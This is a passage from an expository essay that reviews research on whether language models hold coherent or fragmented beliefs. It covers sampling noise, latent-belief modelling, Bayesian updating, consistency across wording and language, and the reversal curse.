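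Real counts would usually be less tidy. Even if Model B's true rate were 50% in both conditions, its two batches of 20 would differ by four or more about 27% of the time, so a result like 12 against 8 would be very weak evidence that the conditions differ. A result like 19 against 1 would almost never come from chance. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) repeatedly asked models for the probability of the same event. The answers varied most for middling probabilities and least near the extremes, as people's do. A claim the model rates near 50% therefore needs more repetitions than one it rates near 0% or 100%.

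Model A's results rule out random sampling as the cause of its different answers, but they don't show that its beliefs are fragmented. The garden prompt might contain evidence that the direct question lacks, or the model might be flattering the gardener. We would still need to ask the follow-up questions about vets and fences.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Its staff annotated the responses to 22 of the questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The chatbots answered many questions reliably, but they were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer altogether.

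Because the question stayed the same, its wording can't explain why a chatbot was wrong one day and right the next. Random sampling can, but so can updates to the model or its hidden instructions, or different search results if the chatbot searches the web before answering. Full Fact also found that several chatbots gave a single answer to questions on which the rules differ among the four nations of the United Kingdom. On those questions, a chatbot could give different answers to users in Wales and England and be right both times.

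*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) repeatedly asked models the same questions, chosen so that neither ambiguity nor indifference could explain a contradiction. The frontier models it tested rarely contradicted themselves. Models that researchers had trained further on narrow tasks, often to study a particular fault, did so much more often, and took incompatible positions on AI safety and on their own introspection. So if a frontier model flatly contradicts itself across two prompts, random sampling isn't the most likely reason, though it could easily be for a narrowly trained model.

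It also matters whether the questions are asked in the same conversation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested whether models' stated probabilities followed basic rules, such as that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1. Probabilities from separate conversations often broke the rules, while those that stronger models gave within one conversation were mostly coherent. Within one conversation, the context includes the model's earlier answers, so it can make later answers fit them. Separate conversations are therefore a harder test, and a better test of whether the model had a single belief before anyone asked.

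### Contradictory answers from a coherent source

Even separate conversations can make a model look more divided than it is. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, considers a network that gives the answer "yes" these probabilities in reply to three questions:

| Question | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Is A true? | 0.4 |
| Is B true? | 0.4 |
| Is A or B true? | 0.8 |

The probabilities are consistent if A and B can't both be true. But if the software always picks the likelier token, the model denies A, denies B and affirms that one of them is true. If the software samples instead, and each question gets its own conversation, the model gives this combination of answers in 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 29%, of trials.

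Goldstein concludes that anything that works by predicting the next word will produce incoherent outputs, and that this may stop language models from having beliefs. Goldstein thinks the problem is less serious within a single conversation, so the agent might be the conversation rather than the underlying model. But the example also supports the more modest conclusion that contradictory answers can come from one coherent set of probabilities, because turning a probability into a yes or a no loses information. To find out whether the source is coherent, we need to check whether a single degree of belief could have produced many answers taken together.

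### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026) built such a test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They treat a model's degree of belief as a latent variable, a quantity that can't be observed directly but can be estimated from its effects. If the model has one belief about a case, one number should be enough to predict its responses to many different requests about that case.

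They used three domains, with 500 cases in each:

- In the medical domain, the model read the profile of a real patient from a US health survey and had to consider whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. One profile describes a 70-year-old man with a body mass index of 24.4 and no history of diabetes or high blood pressure.
- In the social domain, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which some players secretly have the role of werewolf and the others try to identify them and vote them out. The model had to consider whether a certain player was a werewolf.
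- In the scientific domain, it read about two versions of a social science experiment and had to consider which would produce the higher average result.

The model answered 16 prompts for every case. In three, it judged how likely something was, once as a number, once on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely" and once by choosing among five ranges. In the other 13, it made a decision. One of these was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient for kidney disease, and the other 12 were four decision problems, each framed in three ways.

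The three framings are equivalent for anyone who wants the best average result. Let $p$ be the probability that the patient has the disease. One prompt offers a bet that wins $r$ points if the patient has it and loses 1 point otherwise. The bet is worth taking when

$$rp - (1-p) \ge 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p \ge \frac{1}{r+1}$$

Another prompt states that missing a sick patient is $r$ times as bad as screening a healthy one, which leads to the same inequality. The last prompt tells the model to screen anyone whose probability of disease is at least $1/(r+1)$. Smolin and Wilder set $r$ to 2, 4, 9 and 19, which gives thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. A model that has one belief and understands and follows the instructions should decide the same way in all three framings.

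Real models are noisier than that, so Smolin and Wilder don't demand perfect agreement. They write $z$ for the model's latent belief about a case, a number between 0 and 1, and assume that for each decision

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a=1\mid z) = \alpha + \beta\,\text{logit}(z)$$

The left side concerns the probability that the model takes the action, such as recommending screening. The logit of a probability $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which maps values between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line. The slope $\beta$ must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. Each decision has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the model is equally likely to act or not when $\text{logit}(z) = -\alpha/\beta$.

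Suppose, as an invented example, that this tipping point is $z = 0.2$. If $\beta$ is 2, the model recommends screening about 75% of the time when $z$ is 0.3 and 17% of the time when $z$ is 0.1. If $\beta$ is 8, the figures are about 99% and 0.2%, so the model behaves almost as if it had a strict cut-off. The fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can therefore describe a model that has one belief but acts on it badly, either because its decisions are erratic (low $\beta$) or because its cut-off is in the wrong place.

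These restrictions guard against the objection that the theory can fit anything. Smolin and Wilder point out that one number could encode any pattern of behavior if the formula were flexible enough. They also tie $z$ to the probabilities that the model reports, so that the average report at a given $z$ equals $z$. They estimate the formula's constants on one set of cases. Then, for each new case, they infer $z$ from some of the model's responses and use it to predict the others.

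### How well one number predicted the rest

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They scored the predictions with the concordance index and $R^2$. The concordance index is how often the predictions correctly rank two cases to which the model responded differently. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the responses that the predictions account for.

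For the highly capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 and $R^2$ was between 60% and 90%. Their probability reports and decisions predicted each other, and the strongest models came close to acting on a fixed cut-off in $z$. Less capable models scored much lower. They were generally more likely to act when $z$ was higher, but the relationship was weak and noisy.

In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder fitted a shared version of the formula to two of the framings and predicted decisions in the third, for example predicting bets when the fitting data contained none. They also fitted it to two domains and predicted decisions in the third, then withheld a framing and a domain together. For the most capable models, the area under the curve, which is concordance for yes-or-no decisions, stayed close to 1, and $R^2$ was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. This is the strongest result in the paper because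 a theory of belief should predict new kinds of behavior, not just redescribe the old ones.

The weaker models' cut-offs differed systematically among three framings of the same decision problem, and these models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision. These effects were largely absent in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder suggest that the decisions can sometimes come from one shared belief that the model translates into decisions differently under each framing. A weak model that calls an event likely and then turns down a good bet on it may therefore not have two beliefs, just as a person who dislikes risk may turn down a bet they expect to win.

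They also compared predictions based only on the model's numerical probability with predictions based on all its other responses. For the best models, the probability alone recovered over 90% of the predictive performance above chance. For weak models, it recovered much less. So asking a strong model for a probability is a good way to measure the belief that guides its decisions on this type of question.

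The most direct evidence against fragmentation is in the supplement, where Smolin and Wilder refitted the data with two latent numbers per case instead of one, for all nine models in all three domains. If bets drew on one body of belief and medical decisions on another, the second number should have improved the predictions, because the four bets about a patient would agree with one another in ways the other prompts didn't share. The second number barely changed predictive performance, even for the weak models. This suggests that the weak models' inconsistency came mostly from noise and misplaced cut-offs, not from a second belief.

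Another experiment shows how chance variation in a model's reasoning can look like fragmentation. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases in each domain without committing to a number. They sampled five lines of reasoning per case and asked for a probability five times after each. About half of the variance in answers to the same case was between lines of reasoning. In a related test, decisions and probability reports usually predicted each other better when they followed the same line of reasoning than when they followed different ones.

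The answers were similar within each line of reasoning, differed between lines, and fitted the decisions that followed. This pattern looks like fragmentation but doesn't establish it, because the model sampled each line at random from the same prompt and then had that line in its context for everything after. Nothing in the user's situation would reliably bring back the same conclusion, as a language, a role or a type of task might. A good test therefore has to use conditions that the researcher can recreate.

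### Same facts, different decisions

Smolin and Wilder's results are good evidence that framing doesn't divide the beliefs of the strongest models they tested, at least on questions like these. They are much weaker evidence about whether other things do, because the 16 prompts about each patient differed only in the decision they asked about. All 16 contained the patient's full profile, in the same language, and asked for reasoning before the answer.

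The woman in the word puzzle failed because the question didn't make her think of "dreamt". In contrast, every prompt gave Smolin and Wilder's models all the facts of the case and room to think them through. In an access table, the sixteen prompts would be sixteen rows that start with the same facts about the patient. The models still had to apply their own medical knowledge to those facts, so the study shows that they used that knowledge in similar ways when betting and when making clinical decisions. But a model could pass this test and still give different answers about kidney disease in English and Swahili.

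The successful predictions in a new domain show that the way a model turns a belief into a decision carries over from Werewolf to kidney disease. They don't show that the model holds the same belief about a single fact across domains, because no case appeared in more than one domain.

Averages over hundreds of cases can also hide exceptions. If a model had conflicting beliefs about 3% of the patients, the concordance index would hardly change. To look for inconsistent beliefs in people, Sommer and Lombrozo used questions likely to produce conflicts, but Smolin and Wilder didn't choose their cases that way.

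A single latent number also does not show that there is a mind behind it. A simple formula that added up a patient's risk factors and screened everyone above a cut-off would fit Smolin and Wilder's description very well. They accept that a skeptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. They claim only that the description is useful for prediction.

To test for fragmentation, the experiment could leave the facts out of the prompt so that the model has to supply them. It would ask the model about the same facts in two languages, or in the roles of a doctor and a novelist, with several questions and decisions in each condition. If adding a second latent number improved the predictions, mainly for answers within one condition, that would be evidence of two sets of beliefs. If only the cut-offs differed between conditions, that would be evidence of one belief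 expressed in two ways.

### When beliefs and bets disagree

Other researchers have tested whether models' beliefs follow the rules of probability and match the models' own decisions, and the models did much worse on these tests. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small.

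The first experiment tested how models respond to new evidence. Bayes' theorem specifies how far evidence should move a degree of belief. Suppose a model estimates a 20% chance that a patient has diabetes, and is then given a blood test result that it rates as three times as likely in diabetics as in others. Its estimate should rise to about 43%. An estimate of 80% would be inconsistent with its other two answers.

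Pal and colleagues took 767 patient records and gave each model a random part of the measurements, such as age and blood pressure, to get a first estimate $p_1$. They then revealed the remaining measurements, $E$, and got a second estimate $p_2$. They also had the model estimate how likely $E$ would be if the patient did have diabetes, $L_1$, and if not, $L_0$. From these they calculated what the second estimate should have been:

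$$p_2^* = \frac{L_1\,p_1}{L_1\,p_1 + L_0\,(1-p_1)}$$

The measure of mismatch was the average squared difference between $p_2$ and $p_2^*$. It was 0.06 for Llama, equivalent to a gap of about 24 percentage points, and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the other models. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest gap, about 50 points. For every model except GPT-4o, the additional evidence also made the estimate a worse predictor of the actual diagnosis.

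This is a serious failure, but it isn't especially a sign of fragmentation, since a believer with a single body of belief can also be bad at revising it. The method may also have contributed. Pal and colleagues read the diabetes estimates from the probabilities of a one-letter answer, so the models couldn't write out any reasoning, and *From Prompts to Posteriors* found that models without reasoning fail at accurate Bayesian inference. $L_1$ and $L_0$ are also hard to judge, since few people could say how likely a given combination of age, weight and blood pressure is among diabetics.

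Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, found that how closely a model follows Bayes' theorem depends on how it takes in the evidence. They compared several methods using the information processing gap, which measures how far an update departs from the one the theorem requires. Some methods gave nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong in places, so calculating correctly from it gives worse answers.

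Here the results do conflict. Chen and colleagues often got better performance from the models' own non-Bayesian updates, while in six of the seven models that Pal and colleagues tested, the calculated estimate did better than the model's direct one. The findings on model size are also mixed. Among Pal and colleagues' models, the small Llama updated most consistently. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models update more consistently, though the models it tested had only been pretrained. The tasks and methods in these studies differ too much to support a general conclusion about how Bayesian language models are.

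Pal and colleagues' betting experiment bears more directly on fragmentation. They used 366 questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether a leading AI company would have revenue of at least \$100 billion in 2027. They got each model's probability for each event. Separately, they gave the model the market's probability and asked it to bet. A model should bet on an event if its own probability is higher than the market's, and against it if its probability is lower.

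In every version of the test, each model bet on the side that matched its stated belief at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet against their stated beliefs more than half of the time. Yet the bets were consistent with each other. When Pal and colleagues changed how the models should value their winnings, which affects the size of the ideal bet but not its direction, the directions of a model's bets in the two versions had a correlation of about 85–90%. In a control test with a fair coin, every model except Gemma picked the right side each time, so most of them evidently understood how to bet.

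If one fragment guided forecasts and another guided bets, we would expect stable bets that conflict with stable statements. But besides setting a different task, the betting prompt gave the market's probability. That is evidence about the event, so a sensible forecaster would move toward it. This alone shouldn't reverse a bet, because a model that raises its forecast from 30% to 40% when the market's probability is 45% should still bet against the event.

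The example in the prompt is a more likely explanation. The betting prompt that Pal and colleagues print shows a forecaster betting on "Yes" but has no example of a bet on "No". A model that leaned toward the example would bet in a consistent direction whatever it believed. The coin test wouldn't reveal this, because its prompt has an example of each bet. Pal and colleagues could check by reversing the example and by having the model state its own probability in the same reply as the bet. The betting prompt includes an instruction to form an estimate first, but the experiment compares the bet with a probability from a separate prompt. If the estimates in the betting replies matched the bets and differed from the ones the model gave elsewhere, that would be much better evidence for two beliefs.

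Another experiment by Pal and colleagues shows that results can depend heavily on how confidence is measured. They told models that their answers were wrong and recorded how often the models stuck to them. A consistent model should defend the answers it is more confident in. On a scale of this consistency from −1 to +1, GPT-4o mini scored 0.88 on average and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44. But on one set of factual questions, Llama scored 0.64 when its confidence was measured by sampling many answers and −0.89 when it was measured from token probabilities. Llama mostly defended its confident answers by the first measure but abandoned them by the second, so at least one of the measures must be a poor guide to whatever confidence it had.

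*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin et al., 2026) offers a way to check whether a stated belief explains an agent's decisions. If it does, the decisions shouldn't carry any further information about the truth. Suppose a doctor gives two groups of patients the same 30% chance of heart disease but treats only one group. If the treated patients turn out to have heart disease more often, the doctor's decisions used information that the 30% left out. Yamin and colleagues tested GPT, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 on medical diagnosis data. In the heart disease cases, they estimated that each model's decisions carried information beyond its stated probability, so that probability didn't capture everything the model believed.

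Yamin and colleagues also note that an agent can truthfully report beliefs that break the rules of probability. For example, someone's stated chances of rain and of no rain might add up to 110%, yet they might act exactly on what they say. Incoherent probabilities are therefore weak evidence that a belief is insincere or divided. Smolin and Wilder checked whether the beliefs they inferred from all 16 responses followed the same rules, and for highly capable models the violations averaged less than 5% in relative terms. An estimate drawn from many answers may well capture more than a single stated probability does, though the two studies also used different models and measures.

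Pal and colleagues' results mostly don't contradict Smolin and Wilder's, though they appear to. The two studies tested different models, and Pal and colleagues' were older. A model can also use one belief for every decision about a patient and still revise that belief badly when a new test result arrives. The studies come closest to conflicting in their results on bets, where Smolin and Wilder's design is cleaner because their bets included no market price or worked example. Smolin and Wilder's weaker models still treated bets differently from equivalent decisions, as we would expect from Pal and colleagues' results, but a single belief with shifting cut-offs explained the difference well enough.

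## Factual answers that change with wording, task and language

Smolin and Wilder put the facts of each case in the prompt. Other researchers ask the model to recall a fact, then change the wording of the question, the task or the language to see whether the model still recalls it.

### Rewording the question

Early language models often gave different factual answers when the wording changed. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tested BERT and similar models, which fill in a blank in a sentence. It used 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact, such as "*Homeland* premiered on ___" and "*Homeland* originally aired on ___". A consistent model gives the same television network both times, even if it's the wrong one. The most consistent model, BERT-large, gave matching answers for 61% of the pairs of patterns for the same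 fact, even though it could choose only among sensible candidates, such as cities for a birthplace.

Much of this inconsistency comes from ignorance. BERT-large was 65% consistent on facts that it got right with at least one pattern and 48% consistent on the rest. The facts it got right probably include some it didn't know, since a model that guesses eight times may be right once. A model can also be consistent without knowing the facts. A baseline that always gave the most common answer for each kind of fact was perfectly consistent but only 23% accurate. In a later experiment with small models, *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) found that accuracy and consistency under paraphrase rose together as the training data grew.

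Today's best models still occasionally miss easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When a family counted only if the model got all four prompts right on repeated tries, their scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

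Most of that fall comes from misreading pictures. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to visual perception. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) lists the main errors as misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). If the fall divides in the same way as the wrong answers, visual errors account for about 8 of the roughly 11 percentage points. Visual errors, such as overlooking a mug, are not evidence of how a model stores facts.

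The other 3 points are weak evidence of fragmentation too. Any score below 100% falls when a model must get several answers right in a row. If a model had an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right, it would get four in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. Random slips could therefore produce a fall this large even if no variant were harder than the others. The variants also aren't pure paraphrases, since they may change the objects or the layout as well as the wording (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Many of the text prompts test skills rather than stored facts. For example, 52 require the model to obey a restriction on its output, and 32 require it to manipulate symbols by rule.

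In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test of whether wording affects recall of stored facts. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave 13 models ten tasks about each, eight times per task. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. One question about it stays close to Wikipedia's phrasing, while another asks casually about the bassist who started the band with "the three guys from Friends Again". A model passed a question if more than half of its gradable replies were right. They made 104 comparisons between formal and casual wordings, with and without reasoning before the answer, and found no significant difference in any of them.

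The comparisons used only overall success rates, so they could miss differences on individual facts. Suppose 5% of all the facts came out only with the formal wording, and a different 5% came out only with the casual wording. The two rates would be equal, and the test would find no difference. Counting the facts that came out with only one wording would show whether this happened.

Still, these results don't require a model to hold separate beliefs for separate wordings. Much of the inconsistency in the older models came from not knowing the answer, and misread images and random errors can explain most of it in the newer ones. Inconsistency also falls as models become more capable. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, the gap between what a model could do at its best and what it did every time was 7.6 points for the most reliable model and 80.1 for the least reliable. Extra reasoning before the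 answer helped much more with text than with images.

### Producing an answer and confirming one

Changing the task makes more difference. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) begins with a case from September 2023, when ChatGPT could add 7 and 8 but wouldn't confirm that the answer was 15. The access table below shows this case.

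| Elicitation condition | ChatGPT's reply | Information the reply suggests was available |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asks what 7 + 8 is | 15 | That 7 + 8 = 15 |
| Someone asks whether "7 + 8 = 15" is true or false | False | Nothing that supports the sum |

This is the reverse of the "dreamt" puzzle, in which the woman could confirm the word but couldn't produce it. The table is also very small, and either reply could have been a sampling fluke. If ChatGPT would also have called "7 + 8 = 16" false, the second reply may reflect a habit of answering "False" rather than a missing fact.

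Li and colleagues then measured how often a model confirms what it produces, which they call generator-validator consistency. For some tasks, they asked the model for a correct answer and an incorrect one, then had it judge them. For others, they had it choose between two options presented in random order. Chance agreement was 50%. Simply asking a model whether its own answer is right would be a poor test, because a model that always said yes would score 100%.

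GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time on average. It was consistent 95% of the time on trivia questions, such as what Bruce Willis's real first name is, but less often on other tasks, such as changing one number in an equation to reach a new total (62%) and writing in the voice of an assigned character (52%).

Some of those low scores don't involve contradictory beliefs. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the model has to write as an advocate of gun control but writes a text praising the right to bear arms. When later asked who probably wrote the text, it picks the supporter of gun rights. The test counts this as inconsistent, though the second answer is sensible and the mistake was in the writing.

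Li and colleagues also trained away much of the inconsistency. They trained the model Alpaca-30B further on cases in which it had confirmed its own answers, without telling it which answers were correct. Its consistency rose from 60% to 93%, and the improvement carried over to kinds of writing that weren't in the training data. This would be surprising if the model used separate sets of facts to produce and confirm answers, and makes more sense if it had been bad at one of the formats.

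Calderon and colleagues' more recent results look more like the "dreamt" puzzle. They tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the opening of the Wikipedia passage, up to where the answer would appear, and having it either continue the text or answer a question. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but when they answered without reasoning first, they failed to recall 26% to 34%.

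The definitions make that gap look bigger than it is. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it answered all four questions correctly. If a model had an independent 90% chance of success on each task and question, it would appear to store 99% of the facts but recall only 66%. Two of the four questions also reversed the fact, asking for the band instead of the bassist, and models have separate trouble with reversed facts.

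A fairer comparison uses only the two questions that call for the same answer as the passage. GPT-5 reliably answered both for 83% of the facts it had stored. For the other 17%, it could give the answer when shown the passage, which didn't state it, but couldn't do so reliably without the passage.

Guessing from the passage can't be the main explanation, since the researchers chose facts that are hard to guess from the preceding text. The passage about Love and Money may have helped the model, because it names the three former members of Friends Again and a reader can rule them out as the missing bassist, but few people would then come up with "Bobby Paterson".

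Elimination is a bigger problem when the model only has to recognize an answer. Calderon and colleagues also put each question in multiple-choice form, with four options. In the question about the bassist, two of the wrong options are James Grant and Stuart Kerr, who had both been in Friends Again. A model that knew this could discard them without knowing who the bassist was. So a high score on multiple choice doesn't show that the model could have named the answer with a reminder. But when models had to produce the answer, nearly all did worse on reversed questions, while with options to choose from, reversed questions were no harder than the others, and nine of the 13 models did better on them. Elimination doesn't easily explain this difference. Evidently the models had some information about the reversed fact that they couldn't use to answer an open question.

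In models trained to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the model had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of the facts it hadn't stored. These facts need no chain of deductions, so reasoning probably helps the model recall the answer rather than work it out. For example, describing a band's early history might help the model recall a name. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning did more than give the models extra chances to hit on the right answer, because their answers to the same question became more reliably correct. For GPT-5, reasoning raised recall on the questions that matched the passage from 83% of stored facts to about 95%. The small Gemma models, which weren't trained to reason and did so only when prompted, became less reliable.

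Larger models improve more at storing facts than at recalling them. Between the smallest Gemma model and the largest, the share of facts the model hadn't stored fell from 85% to 23%, while the share it had stored but couldn't recall, even with reasoning, rose to about a third. Rare facts are the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited, but without reasoning it could recall 85% of the stored facts in the first group and 63% in the second.

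Uneven access best explains these results, and it is part of what the theory of fragmentation describes. But a model believes that someone other than Bobby Paterson played bass only if it consistently gives the same wrong name and that name fits its other answers about the band. Otherwise, a model that fails to name him may be more like Elga and Rayo's phone book, a single store of information that is much easier to search with some questions than with others.

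### Asking in another language

The actor Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt's characters into German. In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) give this as an example of a fact that is well known in one language and hardly mentioned in others. Meister had an article in the German Wikipedia but not in those of the other 11 languages they studied. They looked for articles that appeared in only one of the 12 languages, assuming that a model would have learned the facts in them mainly from text in that language. They created 384 questions from these articles, translated each into the other 11 languages, and had people check the questions and translations.

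Their transfer score takes the questions that a model answered correctly in the source language and measures the share it also answered correctly in the test language. GPT-4o scored 67%, Gemini 2.0 Pro 65%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 61% and the small model Qwen 2.5 7B 24%. If some of the facts did appear in the training text in several languages, these scores overstate how much the models carried over between languages.

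A model could fail such a test because it doesn't understand the question or can't express the answer in the second language. To check this, Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasing amounts of help.

| What the prompt added to the question | Transfer score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% |
| A general hint to use knowledge from another language | 64% |
| The name of the source language | 70% |
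| The title of the source article | 76% |
| The source article itself | 96% |

Given the article, the model still had to understand the question, find the answer in another language and write it in the language of the question. It succeeded 96% of the time, so poor translation probably explains only about 4 of the 38 points that were missing when it answered without the article. For most of the rest, the model had trouble retrieving the fact.

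Naming the source language raised the score by 8 points. Being told that a fact comes from German sources may rule out a few guesses, but it doesn't tell you who dubs Brad Pitt, so the model must have had some information that the question alone didn't bring out. The hint may work like the reminder of the café in Bendaña and Mandelbaum's example. The larger gain from the title is harder to interpret because a title can give away the answer, as the title of the article about Tobias Meister would for the question about Brad Pitt.

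Transfer between languages depends heavily on the alphabet. Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score was 100% from German to Indonesian, although there were only 16 German questions, and 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese. German and Indonesian are unrelated, but both use the Latin alphabet, and scores were generally high between languages that share it. One possible reason is that many of the answers are names. "Tobias Meister" is spelled the same way in German and Indonesian, but in Japanese the model has to write it in another script. This may be harder from memory than with the article at hand, so the test with the article might understate how much translation matters between languages with different scripts.

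Scores also depend on the direction of transfer. Facts from Hindi sources transferred to other languages 79% of the time on average, but facts from other languages transferred to Hindi only 60% of the time. If the model kept entirely separate knowledge for each language, we wouldn't expect facts to transfer so often or so unevenly. A shared store that the model searches better in some languages than in others fits these figures better, though partly overlapping stores could also produce them.

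Chance could also explain some of the failures. If a model guessed correctly in the source language, the score would count the fact as known and each later wrong guess as a failure of transfer. Repeating the questions in both languages would show how often this happens and whether the wrong answers are stable enough to suggest a conflicting belief.

Larger models still show the effect. Goldman and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and about 72 billion weights. The transfer score rose quickly up to 14 billion weights, but a model five times larger scored only about 7 points higher. The larger models gave more correct answers overall, mainly because they had learned more facts in the source language. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Reasoning before answering might also help, since a model could infer that a question about German dubbing calls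 for what it learned from German text.

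## Whether a newly trained fact spreads to everything it bears on

When a model fails to recall a fact in Japanese, researchers usually don't know how often the fact appeared in its training text, or in which languages. They can avoid this problem by inventing a fact and training the model on it. They then know exactly what text about the fact the model was trained on, and they can check which of its other answers change. The new fact should affect every answer it bears on if the model's beliefs are unified, but it may affect only the answers to questions that resemble the training text if they are fragmented.

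### Facts that work in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts, for example that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. The training sentences always gave the name first for 30 of the facts and the description first for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The researchers then asked about the facts in both orders, using new wordings.

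| Order in the training sentences | Correct when the question kept that order | Correct when the question reversed it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Given a description, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. Larger models did no better. Adding facts that appeared in both orders, which might have taught the model that such sentences are reversible, didn't help either.

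The way language models learn offers a likely explanation. Call the name $A$ and the description $B$. On a sentence that gives the name first, next-token training adjusts the weights to reduce

$$-\log P(A) - \log P(B\mid A)$$

The reversed question calls for $P(A\mid B)$, which isn't in this expression. For a coherent believer, that wouldn't matter. Suppose someone considers 30 people equally likely to be the director, and gives the description a probability of 0.5 for Daphne and 0.001 for each of the others. By Bayes' theorem, they should be about 95% sure that the director is Daphne:

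$$P(A\mid B) = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 29 \times 0.001} \approx 0.95$$

A language model computes each of these probabilities from its weights rather than deriving one from the other, and training on one can leave the other unchanged. Berglund and colleagues call the training update "myopic" for this reason, though they offer this only as a sketch of an explanation.

The same models answered correctly when the fact was in the context. GPT-3 was right 100% of the time when it was given the sentence in one order and asked a question in the other. So it could make the inference from a sentence in its context, but not from what it had stored in its weights.

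Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when asked about those same parents, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name Pfeiffer's son. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what is in GPT-4's training data, and its developers may have trained it to avoid revealing information about private individuals.

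Some apparent failures of reversal aren't failures. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a sentence can change its meaning. For example, "Daphne is a director" doesn't imply "the director is Daphne".

### Practice at the reverse question

If next-token training causes the problem, a model that learns to predict in both directions should avoid it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model that learns partly by filling in gaps, was about 80% accurate on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues got much better results on reversals by also training models on text in reverse order, with names and other chosen phrases left intact. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning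 Failures* (2026) observes that the proposed remedies generally work by showing the model both directions. But the failure isn't inevitable for next-token predictors. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), Ma, Huang and colleagues raised a small model's success on reversals from almost zero to 50% by changing its training data.

A model that answers in both directions may still have learned two separate things. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in words hidden from a sentence. BERT-Large then reached 86% accuracy on reversed questions about invented celebrities, and a version of Gemma 3 reached 45%. Accuracy fell to 0% when the researchers never hid the name, so that the models never had to predict it from the description. This training therefore seems to work by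 giving the model practice at the reversed question.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the models' activations when they answered questions about a fact in each direction. The activations were far apart, which the researchers take as a sign that the models store the fact as two entries. This is weak evidence, because they compared activations at the point where the model predicts its answer, and the answer is a different name or phrase in each direction. A single entry used for both questions could produce a similar gap.

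Reasoning before answering helps models combine newly trained facts, which supports the idea that they hold facts in a single store with uneven access. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on invented facts and then rewarded it for reasoning its way to correct answers. The model could then combine facts it had learned separately, such as that an invented kind of animal belongs to a larger group and that the group is warm-blooded, to conclude that the animal is warm-blooded. It did this about as well as when all the training documents were in its context.

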